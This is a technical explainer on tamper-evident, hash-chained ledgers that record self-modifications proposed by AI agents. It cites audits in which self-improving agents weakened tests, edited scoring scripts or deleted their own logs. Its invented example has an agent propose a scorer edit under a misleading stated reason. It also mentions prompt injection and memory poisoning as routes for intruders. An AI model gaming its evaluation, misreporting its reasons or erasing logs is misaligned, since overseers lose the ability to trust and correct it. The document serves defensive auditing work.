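# Tamper-evident change logs for AI agents that modify themselves

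## Agents that change themselves and the need for a record

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. The software builds a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final reply.

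Everything in this cycle apart from the model belongs to the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its tools and keeps its state. The harness has a large effect on results. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) used per solved task can differ by an order of magnitude between harnesses. Harnesses can also become outdated when the model changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how engineers added context resets to a harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, so the resets were no longer useful.

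Programmers used to make such repairs by hand, but some agents now make them too. These repairs are a form of self-modification, which is a lasting change that an agent proposes to its own instructions, memory, tools, harness code or weights. The idea is older than language models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that programs that alter their own instructions while running have a long history in computer science.

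One practical reason to let agents change themselves is that revising an agent's harness can improve its performance. In a test by Shah and Kathrotia, a model using a 142-line harness solved 2 of 40 held-out bug-fixing tasks. After an automated optimiser revised the harness one module at a time, with a check on each revision, the same model solved 16. The test was small, and a second model wrote the revisions, but in other systems the agent's own model writes them.

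An agent that changes in this way is no longer the agent its owners tested. Anyone who has to explain its behaviour later needs to know what changed, when, and who or what allowed it. A ledger, an append-only log of proposals, decisions and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version), can supply that history if nobody has secretly edited it. This is why people are interested in tamper-evident ledgers, where alterations can be detected even if nothing prevents them.

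### What an agent can change

Instruction files are the simplest case. They hold standing guidance, such as a project's coding conventions, that the harness puts into the prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, people write these files, while Claude writes its own notes, called "auto memory", from a user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of every conversation, so a note from one session shapes the next.

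An agent's persistent state can include more than its memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also counts permissions, stored credentials, open commitments and the conditions that trigger an action, because any of them can steer or authorise what the agent does later.

Nous Research describes its *Hermes Agent* as self-improving. The agent creates "skills", which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts for a kind of task. According to Nous Research, it can also edit existing skills in place, including those in directories it shares with other AI tools.

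Harness code includes the agent's loop, its handling of context and the checks that run before it stops. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) treats the agent's entire source code as open to revision, along with a set of notes on its evolution. Only a lower layer that calls the model, executes commands and records the run stays fixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a design that goes further by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that modifies it in a single editable program, so that the procedure for making changes can also change.

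All of this is text, or mostly text, so a programmer can compare two versions of an instruction file, a skill or a Python module and see which lines differ. In this report, a patch is one proposed self-modification stated as an exact difference of this kind. Some tools are harder to compare this way because they run on remote servers, which, as Bolin points out, can change the list of tools they offer mid-conversation. Someone reading the agent's files then sees at most a new description and none of the code behind it.

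Changes to a model's weights are harder to review. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training. Two versions of a weight file may differ in nearly every number, and a reader could not tell from a list of the differences how the behaviour has changed. A ledger can identify the file in use and the training run that produced it, but a reviewer has to test the new model to find out what the patch did. Several self-modifying systems avoid this problem by leaving the weights unchanged. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the unchanged weights as a reason why the changes in its system stay inspectable and reversible.

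The effect of a patch can be hard to predict even when the patch is easy to read. In one arm of Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the optimiser could only add written rules, and its first rule forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar code base, the share of runs that ended with such a change rose from 15% to 30%, the opposite of what anyone reading the rule would have expected. The ledger shows readers exactly what changed, but they need other evidence to learn the effect.

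### Who proposes, who decides, who writes it down

The agent proposes a patch, and a gate approves or blocks it. The gate is a check outside the agent and may consist of tests, a written policy, a person or a mix of these. A recorder then writes the proposal and the decision into the ledger as an entry.

Tayebati and colleagues built a system that keeps the agent away from the other two jobs. When the agent's scores stall or drop, it inspects the failure and writes a candidate rule for itself. The gate then replays up to five recorded sessions with the rule added, including at most three with the failure the rule is meant to fix and at most two in which some aspect of the work went well. To pass, the rule must raise its target score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in one of the failed sessions, and no score in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more. If no suitable recordings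 exist, the gate uses a weaker trial over the next few sessions. The agent has no tool that can edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored sessions or the record of promotions.

A rule on trial must be in force for its effects to be measured, so it can influence the agent before the gate rejects it. A "blocked" change is therefore a patch that the gate rejected and that never became a lasting change, though it may have affected the agent during the trial.

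Shah and Kathrotia make the separation a rule, under which an editable harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. *PACE* (2026) does not go so far. In it, an agent built on a small frozen model edits its own prompts and Python code. A validation gate rejects edits that bring too little improvement, and the functions that call the model are off limits, but the agent itself records the accuracy reached after an accepted edit.

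The gate and the recorder may well share a program, but then a faulty or compromised gate writes the only record of its own decisions. Moving the log out of the agent's reach doesn't guarantee a complete record either, because the recorder can log only the proposals that reach it. Anthropic's hosted agents keep their log outside the harness, where it survives a crash, but the harness still sends the events to be logged. If an agent could edit that part of its harness, it could stop events from reaching the log without altering the existing entries.

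### A changelog is not a log of actions

Anthropic defines its log, the session, as "the append-only log of everything that happened", which covers messages, tool calls and results. If the harness fails, a new one reads the session and continues from the last event. Most agent logs are of this kind, including tamper-evident ones. For instance, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes an audit trail with a record for each action.

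A ledger of self-modifications records changes to the agent itself rather than its actions. Suppose a coding agent delivered untested code on a Tuesday. The log of actions shows that it ran no tests that day. The ledger shows whether the rule about running tests was in force and, if not, which patch removed it and what allowed that patch to be applied. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists assurances about the agent and about its actions as separate claims that need separate evidence. An operator who claims that the deployed agent is the documented one has to produce matching identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and the controls in force. An operator who claims that every external action is logged has to reconcile the log with an independent record of those actions.

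The two kinds of log overlap, because an attempt to edit an instruction file is also a tool call. But a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and a line showing that the agent wrote to a file may not include the gate's decision or the agent's state before and after the write. An investigator would want both logs, with cross-references between them.

### A ledger with six entries

Consider an invented coding agent that can propose changes to its instructions, tools and settings. Its ledger reads as follows.

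| Entry | Content | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting state of the agent | none |
| 1 | A rule to rerun the tests | approved |
| 2 | A tenfold rise in the agent's own tool budget | blocked |
| 3 | A new parsing tool | approved |
| 4 | An edit to the script that scores the agent | blocked |
| 5 | A rule that relies on the parsing tool | approved |

Entry 2 closely resembles a change in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, where the optimiser proposed raising the agent's turn limit from 12 to 18. Accuracy jumped on the development tasks but dropped on the validation tasks, token use exceeded its cap, and the gate rejected the patch. A request for more resources can be an honest attempt to do better, and nothing in entry 2 shows otherwise.

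Entry 4 is more troubling because it affects how the agent is evaluated, not just the agent itself. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents frequently made this kind of change, weakening test assertions or editing scoring scripts when they had access to those files.

The current agent consists of the starting state plus entries 1, 3 and 5. Its files hold no trace of entries 2 and 4, so if those entries are lost from the ledger, inspecting the agent will not recover them. Entry 5 depends on entry 3, so withdrawing the parsing tool would also affect entry 5.

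### Who might want the record changed

Zhao argues that whether a record deserves trust depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Three parties are a concern for this ledger.

The agent itself is the most obvious party that might tamper with the record, and it can do so without intending to deceive. A search that keeps any patch that raises the score will also keep one that raises it by interfering with the evidence. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of commercial coding harnesses which found that agents can modify or delete their own local execution logs. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes a non-adversarial agent and offers no defence against one that manipulates the evaluator or finds another way to make a change last.

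An intruder may get in with a stolen password or through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent will read so that the model follows it as an instruction. Self-modification makes an intrusion last. Ding and colleagues describe poisoned memory that enters in one ordinary interaction and takes effect long after the attacker's session has ended. If an intruder had supplied the parsing tool in entry 3, they would want the entry to describe something harmless or carry an earlier date.

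The operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, could also tamper with the log. Operators usually own the machine, the gate and the storage, so they have the easiest access. After an accident they may also have the strongest motive, because entry 4 shows that the agent had tried to tamper with its own scoring and that the operator was in a position to know. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, existing platforms for monitoring agents assume a cooperative operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs. If the log stays within the operator's domain, it may give evidence of tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

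### Digests and signatures

Two standard tools of cryptography help against such edits. The first, a cryptographic hash function, takes data of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest, which acts as a fingerprint of the data. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. Its digest for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and its digest for "Hello" begins 185f8db3, with no visible relation between the two. Some inputs must share a digest, because there are more possible inputs than digests, but finding any such pair is infeasible. The generic method for SHA-256 takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. Anyone who kept the digest of entry 2 can therefore hash the entry again a year later and see whether even one character has changed. A match shows that the bytes are the same but, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* stresses, not that the entry was true or who wrote it.

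A digital signature ties a log entry to a private key. The signer holds this key and publishes a matching public key. The signing algorithm computes the signature from the private key and the entry's digest. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and nobody can feasibly forge it without the private one. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this text, so its value depends on where the key is kept. In an early Anthropic design, access tokens sat in the same container as the code that Claude generated, so a prompt injection could expose them just by persuading Claude to read its own environment. The engineers then moved the tokens to where that code could not reach them. A recorder's signing key also needs to be kept where the agent's code cannot reach it. This protects the key from the agent and from an intruder who gets no further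 than the agent's sandbox, but not from an operator who holds the key.

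## What an entry contains

An entry should let someone who was not involved work out, long after the event, what the agent proposed, what the gate decided and which version of the agent ran afterwards. The table shows every field of entry 4 from the example, with the question each one lets an auditor answer. The digests are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| Field | Entry 4 | Audit question |
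|---|---|---|
| Format version | 1 | Which rules apply when a program reads and checks the entry? |
| Sequence number | 4 | Where does the entry belong, and is one missing before it? |
| Time | 2026-09-14, 10:32:07 UTC | When did the recorder write it? |
| Proposer | Coding agent, session 212, model identifier | Who or what wanted the change? |
| Patch | Digest 7be1904c. In score.py, replace "output equals expected answer" with "output is not empty" | What exactly would have changed? |
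| Stated reason | "The scorer rejects correct answers that differ only in spacing." | How did the proposer justify it? |
| State digest before | c41f07a2 | Which version of the agent was the patch meant for? |
| State digest after | c41f07a2 | Which version ran afterwards? |
| Test evidence | Not run | What results did the gate have? |
| Gate version | 30d9e5b8 | Which checks produced the decision? |
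| Decision | Blocked | What happened to the patch? |
| Reason for decision | protected_file: score.py | Which rule settled it? |
| Approver | None (automatic) | Did a person take responsibility? |
| Previous digest | a86b21f3 | Which entry came directly before? |

The two state digests match because the gate blocked the patch, which would have let any non-empty output pass. The stated reason sounds sensible because a scorer can be too strict about spacing, but it doesn't match what the patch does. A reviewer can spot that mismatch only if the ledger holds both the patch and the stated reason.

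### Reading the fields

The time comes from the recorder's clock, which the operator can set. The sequence number doesn't depend on the clock, so it is the better guide to the order of events.

The agent's name alone is little help in tracing where a proposal came from, so an entry also records the session number and the model identifier. An investigator can use the session number to find the log of that session's actions, and the model identifier to see which model was in use. *Agent Flight Recorder* also keeps digests of the documents and tool outputs that an action drew on. If a web page with planted instructions had led the agent to propose the parsing tool in entry 3, those digests would help an investigator find the page.

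A stated reason is most useful when somebody can test it. *Mara Chain* (2026) describes a self-evolving system in which a coding agent writes each new version and a changelog entry listing every edit and the failure it resolves. A reviewer can rerun the failed task to see whether the edit helped. *Agent Flight Recorder* omits the model's private reasoning because its form varies between models, it may expose private or proprietary material, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. The stated reason therefore shows what the agent claimed, which may not be what caused the proposal.

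The digest of the agent's state before the patch guards against stale proposals. An agent may write a patch for one version of its instructions while another patch replaces that version. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check in a gate for AI agents that coordinate hospital care. Those agents propose actions such as referrals rather than changes to themselves, but each ledger entry has many of the same fields. The gate caught all 300 proposals that the researchers replayed with a digest of superseded patient data.

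Test evidence should include the scores and a digest of the full results, so that nobody can later swap in a better set. "Not run" in entry 4 is clearer than a blank, which could mean the results were lost.

The same results can lead to different decisions under different versions of the gate. If somebody lowered the 0.05 threshold in Tayebati and colleagues' gate to 0.01, a patch that had failed could then pass. SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, therefore requires its *verification summary* records to include the address of the policy that a check applied, and recommends including a digest of the policy's exact version. Wu and colleagues go further and record a digest of the gate software itself, so that an auditor can reconstruct a decision using the same build. In the example, the gate version should cover score.py too. Otherwise, entries would show the same gate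 version before and after an approved change to the scoring.

A short code for the gate's reason is easier to check and count than a paragraph of prose. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) allows or denies agents' tool calls and gives each denial a code such as "path_denied:/etc/passwd". In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), when the supervising agent declines a proposal, it logs the invariant (a condition that must always hold) that the proposal would have broken. When it accepts one, it logs the new state with a proof that every invariant still holds.

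A typed name is weak evidence that a person approved a patch, because anyone who can write entries can type one. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a signature that ties the approver to the specific action, and also records the prompt the approver saw. The prompt shows what the person approved, which may have been a one-line summary rather than the full 200-line patch.

An entry can also list the earlier entries it relies on. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), a library for tracing AI-assisted conclusions back to their evidence, gives every event such links. In the example, entry 5 would link to entry 3, whose parsing tool it needs. AuditWeave also records a human sign-off as a separate event, so a reviewer can sign off a week later without editing the original entry.

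### Patches that never took effect

A patch can come to nothing in several ways, and a single label such as "rejected" would hide the differences.

A patch is blocked when the gate decides to reject it, withdrawn when the proposer takes it back before the decision, and timed out when nobody decides by the deadline. Recording a timeout as a block would credit the gate with a rejection it never made. The ledger should also include withdrawn patches, because the agent would still have proposed its edit to the scoring script even if it had taken the edit back a second before the decision.

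The fourth case is a patch that the gate approved but that failed to install, for instance because the disk was full. Someone who reads only the decision will think the patch was installed, but the state digest taken after the attempt shows whether it was. If that digest equals the one from before the attempt, either nothing changed or the installer undid its changes. If it matches neither the old state nor the intended one, the agent is running in a partly installed state that nobody tested.

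Some gates also return proposals for revision. The ledger can record each returned version as blocked and link the next version to it. Wu and colleagues do something similar, assigning one identifier to each attempt and another to the whole episode. Revisions can be numerous. In a bench test they ran, 656 of 674 transactions went through revision, with an average of about 2.5 rounds per transaction.

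A live trial of a rule needs its own entry when it starts. Otherwise, the ledger will show the wrong state for the sessions in which that rule was in force.

### A crash between decision and installation

After the gate approves the parsing tool in entry 3, the harness copies the file into place and the recorder then writes the entry. If the machine loses power between these two steps, the agent has a tool that is missing from the ledger. Writing the entry first only reverses the problem, since a crash before the copy leaves an entry for a tool the agent doesn't have.

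The recorder stores the proposal and the decision before anything changes, and adds the outcome in a separate entry afterwards. An approval without an outcome marks the point where the process stopped. On restart, the recorder computes a digest of the current state and compares it with the digest from before the patch and the digest the patch should have produced. The comparison shows whether the patch was never installed, was installed without a record, or was only partly installed.

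*LogAct* (2026) describes a design in which agents log each intention before carrying it out. The design normally allows only one unfinished intention at a time, so a crash leaves at most one to resolve. It also avoids simply replaying the log after a crash, because some commands have a different effect the second time. For example, replaying a patch that appends a rule to an instruction file would add the rule twice.

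*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) separates proposal records from decision records for another reason. The proposal record holds the change, the version it starts from and any open conflicts. The decision record holds the actor, the authority the actor claims, the governing policy and the rationale. A rejection closes the proposal and leaves the approved state unchanged. By contrast, *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* calls for exactly one entry per decision. That can work when one program decides and updates the state in a single step, but installing files on a disk takes several steps. The six-entry example shows one row per patch only to keep the table short.

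### The same content, the same bytes

A hash function works on bytes and knows nothing of their meaning. Here are two ways to write part of entry 4 in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

`{"seq":4,"decision":"blocked"}`

`{"decision":"blocked","seq":4}`

If two JSON entries differ only in the order of their names, a program that parses them gets the same record, because that order carries no meaning in a JSON object. But their bytes differ, so SHA-256 gives two unrelated digests. Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* demonstrates this with a similar pair and lists other causes, such as extra spaces or writing 1.0 for 1. An auditor who loads a ledger into one program and exports it from another could therefore get digests that no longer match, even though the records are unchanged.

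Canonical serialization prevents this by allowing only one way to write the same content. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines such a form for JSON. A program removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names in every object, writes numbers in a fixed style (4.50 becomes 4.5, and 1E30 becomes 1e+30) and encodes the result as UTF-8. Both versions above come out as the second one. Items in a list keep their order because it can carry meaning. The document is informational, not an Internet standard.

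In RFC 8785, Rundgren and colleagues treat numbers as double-precision values, which hold every whole number exactly only up to about 9 quadrillion, or 16 digits. A time in nanoseconds since 1970 now has 19 digits, so it can be rounded. Bernstein's *Tracker audit log*, the documentation for a log of issue-tracker activity, specifies RFC 8785 and stores such times as integers. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing numbers this large as text, which avoids the rounding.

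Two file names that look identical can have different digests, because Unicode allows "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and RFC 8785 deliberately leaves text unchanged. Instead of JSON, *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a deterministic form of CBOR, a binary format, whose rules also fix the order of names and the encoding of numbers.

### When the format changes

Suppose version 2 of the recorder adds a "risk level" field to every entry. If the new checking program includes an empty "risk level" field when it recomputes the digests of old entries, the bytes will differ from those the recorder originally hashed, and every old entry will look altered.

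waxseal, an open-source Python library for agent audit trails, was a response to problems of this kind. According to its documentation, one production system widened the set of fields it hashed without marking a new version, and every historical row then failed verification. In the other case, an agent-memory tool shipped a database change by accident. After the developers went back to the older program, it found a database at version 65, knew versions only up to 53 and refused to run. The only way around the refusal disabled the safety check entirely.

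A version label in each entry solves the first problem if the checking program keeps the old rules. Bernstein's documentation requires a parallel reader for the earlier format whenever the version number increases. waxseal uses a digest of the format's description as the label, so adding a field changes the label without a programmer having to update it. It also hashes only a short fixed header, which includes a digest of the payload (the detailed content, such as the patch and test results), so the payload's structure can change without affecting the chain.

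When waxseal doesn't recognize an entry's label, it returns "unverifiable" rather than "broken". This avoids a false alarm, but under the documented order of checks, someone who edits an entry could also avoid a "broken" result by adding a made-up label. An auditor should treat such an entry as unresolved until somebody finds the right reader. *Soei* (2026), a logging design for teams of coding agents, groups entries into segments and gives each segment a manifest that commits to its format and policy versions. Checking an entry against that manifest could reveal that its label was made up.

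### Building a state digest

A state digest covers everything that defines the agent's behaviour at one moment. The usual way to build one is from a manifest, a list of the agent's components with a digest for each. For the state in entry 4, the manifest might read:

| Component | Digest or identifier |
|---|---|
| harness/loop.py | 0b77d9e4 |
| instructions.md | 9f2c61d0 |
| model | provider's identifier |
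| settings.json | e27d4b13 |
| tools/parse.py | 51c08ea7 |

The recorder hashes the bytes of each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It sorts the manifest by name, writes it in canonical form and hashes it to get the state digest, c41f07a2. A change to any listed file therefore changes the state digest. The manifest includes names because renaming a file can change whether the harness loads it. The whole manifest is worth keeping because comparing it with another shows which file differs, which the state digests alone can't show.

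Deciding what the state digest should cover is harder than computing it. *Agent Flight Recorder* records digests of the agent's program, tool wrappers and loaded skills, but memory and permissions also affect behaviour. Including temporary files would change the digest every few seconds for no useful reason. The ledger has to be excluded because a state digest can't cover the entry that contains it.

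The manifest can hold a digest of weights stored on the operator's own machine, as it can for any other file. A new digest reveals little about behaviour, though, because converting the weights to lower numerical precision changes the digest but may leave behaviour almost the same.

An operator who rents a model over the internet can't hash its weights. Kodathala tested 15 models through a commercial routing service and describes the providers' endpoints as "proprietary and non-stationary". He archived the exact identifiers with every request and response, so others can audit the runs even though they can't repeat them on a frozen model. A state digest that covers only the identifier stays the same if the provider changes the model behind it.

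### Deleting data from a permanent record

A ledger keeps everything, but data-protection law can require an operator to delete personal data. A patch to the agent's memory might contain a customer's phone number, and the stated reason for the patch might quote her message. Removing the entry would break the chain and look like tampering.

A log can allow sensitive content to be deleted without breaking the chain if it stores the content separately and chains only a digest of it. Kodathala's gateway stores message texts, tool arguments and results in encrypted database columns. The digest of each row covers the decision and digests of the content, but not the encrypted columns. Once a row passes its retention period, a redaction pass empties those columns and marks the row as redacted, and the redaction is logged as a new entry. An auditor can still verify the chain and see what the decision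 was, but can no longer read the deleted content.

Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that more often means destroying an encryption key. Emptying a column does not change older backups of the database, and his gateway encrypts all sensitive columns under one master key, so anyone with that key and an old backup could still read the message. If each payload had its own key, destroying that key would make every encrypted copy of the payload unreadable. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives each event its own key so that an operator can disclose one event without the rest. But it derives those keys from a master secret, and anyone who holds the secret can derive a destroyed key again. Deletion therefore requires an independent random key for each payload.

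The digest left after deletion can still reveal the data. For example, a modern graphics card can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in seconds and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the recorder can hash the content together with a salt, a long random value stored beside the content. Once the operator deletes both, someone guessing the number would also have to guess the salt. A salt that stays in the entry would not give this protection. *Soei* uses salted digests even for file paths, which are often easy to guess. The log-redaction tool documented in Cisco AI Defense's *Redaction* replaces each sensitive value with its length and a short digest, but omits the digest for short values. Kodathala mentions no salt for the content digests that remain in his log.

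The permanent part of an entry may also contain some personal data. For instance, if a reason code quotes a file path, redaction would leave the path and any name in it. waxseal can replace secrets with a placeholder before it hashes or stores anything, so the original never enters the ledger. But if it does this to a patch, the digest covers the redacted text and no longer matches the change the agent received.

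## How chaining exposes tampering

A digest kept for each entry lets an auditor see whether that entry has changed, but not whether another entry is missing or out of order. A hash chain covers those cases too, because each digest also depends on the one before it. The rule for entry i is:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> || i || c<sub>i</sub>)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins byte strings end to end. The three inputs are the digest of the previous entry, the sequence number, and c<sub>i</sub>, the canonical bytes of the rest of the entry. The recorder stores h<sub>i</sub> beside the entry and copies it into the next one as the "previous digest". The gateway Kodathala built computes the digests of its log rows this way.

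The head is the digest of the latest entry. Since the recorder computes each digest from the one before, the head depends on every byte of every entry, and its 32 bytes are enough to identify the whole history up to that point.

Entry 0 has no predecessor, so the format must fix a value to replace the missing digest. The logging software in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS". Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, use twenty zero bytes and note that the choice doesn't affect security. The recorder and the auditor only have to use the same value.

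The boundaries between fields matter more. Suppose a recorder joined the approver's name to the reason with no separator. "Ann" followed by "a minor fix" gives the same characters as "Anna" followed by " minor fix", so someone could change the approver from Ann to Anna without changing the digest, because the hash function would receive identical bytes both times. Canonical JSON prevents this inside c<sub>i</sub> by separating the fields with quotation marks and commas. The other two inputs can have fixed lengths, for instance 32 bytes for the previous digest and 8 for the sequence number, so there is only one way to split the bytes.

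### Checking a ledger

The auditor needs the ledger, the rules of its format, and a head obtained independently of the ledger. A program then does the following, stopping at the first failure:

1. Set the expected previous digest to the fixed starting value and the expected sequence number to 0.
2. Read the next entry and check that it has the expected sequence number.
3. Check that the previous digest in the entry equals the expected one.
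4. Put the entry into canonical form, compute its digest from the formula, and compare the result with the digest stored beside the entry.
5. Make the computed digest the new expected previous digest, add one to the expected sequence number, and return to step 2 until no entries are left.
6. Compare the last computed digest with the auditor's head.

If the ledger has grown since the auditor obtained the head, the program makes the final comparison at the entry that was newest at that time. An entry count kept with the head identifies that entry.

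Steps 2 to 4 compare parts of the ledger with each other, which helps to locate damage, but only step 6 compares the ledger with something its keeper cannot change. Kodathala's verifier reports separate errors for a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous digest and a wrong digest of the row itself, so an investigator gets a first hint of what happened.

AuditWeave, Nakrani's evidence-tracing library, has a similar verifier. It recomputes each event's digest and checks the link to the previous event. On one processor core, it checked 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, while adding the same data to an ordinary list took 0.24. The added delay is tiny compared with a call to a language model, which typically takes tens of milliseconds or more.

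### Four attempts on the example

Here is the six-entry ledger again with its digests, which are invented and shortened as before. The auditor holds the head b93a4f18.

| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting state | 00000000 | 3d5e90b7 |
| 1 | Rule to rerun the tests, approved | 3d5e90b7 | f4120c6a |
| 2 | Tenfold tool budget, blocked | f4120c6a | 68cb37d1 |
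| 3 | Parsing tool, approved | 68cb37d1 | a86b21f3 |
| 4 | Edit to the scoring script, blocked | a86b21f3 | 05e7d94c |
| 5 | Rule that relies on the parsing tool, approved | 05e7d94c | b93a4f18 |

The next table shows what happens if somebody tampers with the ledger and repairs nothing else. The last column describes a simpler log, in which each entry has a checksum of its own content but no number or link. A false entry inserted into that log has a correct checksum.

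| Tampering | First failure in the chain | Separate checksums |
|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 | Entry 2, own digest (step 4) | Entry 2 fails |
| Delete entry 4 | Entry 5, sequence number (step 2) | All match |
| Insert a false entry after entry 3 | The true entry 4, sequence number (step 2) | All match |
| Swap entries 1 and 2 | The entry now in second place, sequence number (step 2) | All match |

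A competent tamperer would also update the digests. Suppose the operator changes "tenfold" to "twofold" in entry 2, so that the agent's request looks modest. The edited entry's digest is 1e96f2a5, and the operator stores that in place of 68cb37d1. With separate checksums, this would complete the forgery. In the chain, entry 2 now passes, but entry 3 fails at step 3 because it still lists 68cb37d1 as the previous digest. Correcting that field changes entry 3's digest, which breaks the link from entry 4, and so on to the end of the ledger. Once the operator has corrected every entry, the ledger is consistent but has a different head, so it fails at step 6.

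Deleting entry 4 leaves a gap in the entry numbers. If the operator renumbers entry 5 as entry 4, the renumbered entry still lists 05e7d94c as its previous digest, but the entry now before it has the digest a86b21f3. Repairing the link would again change the head.

An insertion is harder to locate. Suppose an intruder installs a tool without going through the gate and then forges an approval for it after entry 3. The forged entry can have the right number, the right previous digest and a correct digest of its own, so it passes every check. The failure appears at the true entry 4, which now has the wrong number. Even if the intruder renumbers it, its previous digest is still wrong. The reported position shows where the chain breaks, so an investigator should examine the entries on both sides of it.

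The order of entries can matter too. A request for a larger tool-call budget looks more reasonable after a rule to rerun the tests than before it, so swapping entries 1 and 2 would make the request look less reasonable than it was. Renumbering the entries wouldn't hide the swap, because the budget request lists f4120c6a as its previous digest but now follows an entry with the digest 3d5e90b7.

Nakrani tested these four kinds of tampering in 500 random trials each, and his verifier detected the tampering in all 2,000. As he points out, the construction guarantees this result, so the trials tested his code rather than the idea.

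Separate checksums could give the same protection if the auditor held a trusted copy of all of them, in order, but that list would grow with every entry. With a chain, the auditor needs a trusted copy of only the head.

### Why one head is enough

Suppose an operator shows the auditor a false history that passes every check and ends in the head hash the auditor holds. The true history ends in the same hash, so the two can be compared backward from that point.

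Both histories end with the digest b93a4f18, which the hash function computed from a previous digest, a number and the content of an entry. If these inputs differ between the histories, two different inputs have produced the same digest, which is called a collision. If the inputs are identical, the last entries and the digests before them are also identical, because the input bytes can be split into those three parts in only one way. The comparison then moves back one entry and repeats. The histories differ somewhere, so the comparison must reach a collision before it runs out of entries.

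For instance, if the false history differs only in the wording of entry 2, entries 5, 4 and 3 are identical in both histories, and the collision is at entry 2, where two different texts have the digest 68cb37d1. If the false history leaves out entry 4, the collision is at the last entry, which is numbered 4 in one history and 5 in the other.

Anyone who can produce a false history with the right head has therefore found a collision, and for SHA-256 that is infeasible.

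The argument also needs the auditor to already hold a true head, meaning one that came from the genuine ledger before the tampering, by a route the tamperer did not control. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening the genome designs of AI agents, states this condition for its own hash-chained log. In its current release, the same administrator controls the log and the verifier, so the chain can expose accidental damage and tampering by people without administrator rights, but not an administrator who recomputes the whole chain. An auditor also cannot use a true head to detect events that the recorder never wrote down.

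The guarantee holds only while the hash function is secure. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, note that breaking the function would cast doubt on every record made with it, including old ones. They propose renewing the records. For a ledger, this means computing a digest of the old ledger with a stronger function and depositing it with an outside party while the old function is still secure. Anyone who later learns to find collisions in the old function could not use them to alter the renewed part undetected.

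### Evidence of tampering, not prevention

A hash chain is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, meaning that its keeper can still change or delete any entry, but the tampering can be detected. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying the digital records it holds, and set out to make detection reliable instead.

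Write-once storage works differently from chaining, because the device itself prevents data from being overwritten. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing somebody from deleting log entries takes hardware, such as a writable CD-ROM or a paper printout, because no cryptographic method can do it. But a remote auditor cannot easily tell whether the device works as its owner claims. In the slides for their talk, Crosby and Wallach object that the security of write-only appliances "depends on correct operation", whereas the keeper of a cryptographic log can prove that it behaved correctly.

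Chaining works well with write-once storage. If a check fails, the auditor knows that the ledger is not the original but cannot restore the original from the chain alone. The auditor can instead retrieve a copy from write-once storage and use the head to confirm that it is genuine.

Detection also depends on somebody running the check. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log's keeper who knows nobody will ever audit a particular head is free to tamper with the entries it covers. An operator that verifies its ledger only after an accident may learn that an entry changed sometime in the past two years. Nightly checks against a head stored elsewhere would have identified the day.

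### From lab notebooks to public logs

Linked records predate both blockchains and AI agents. Haber and Stornetta started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to add or remove one without leaving signs. Digital files lack this protection, so the two researchers looked for a way to date the data itself that would work on any medium, even if the service issuing the dates was dishonest.

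In their scheme, a client sends the digest of a document to a time-stamping service. The service returns a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the client's identity and the digest. The certificate also includes the same details from the previous request and a hash of the previous certificate's linking information. The service then tells each client who made the next request. Anyone who doubts a date can ask the neighbouring clients for their certificates and check whether they are consistent with the disputed one.

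Because of the links, the service cannot give a document a future date, since the certificate would have to include details of requests that have not arrived yet. It also cannot backdate a document, because other people already hold the certificates that should mention it. The remaining way to cheat is to invent a whole chain of false certificates, long enough that whoever is checking gives up.

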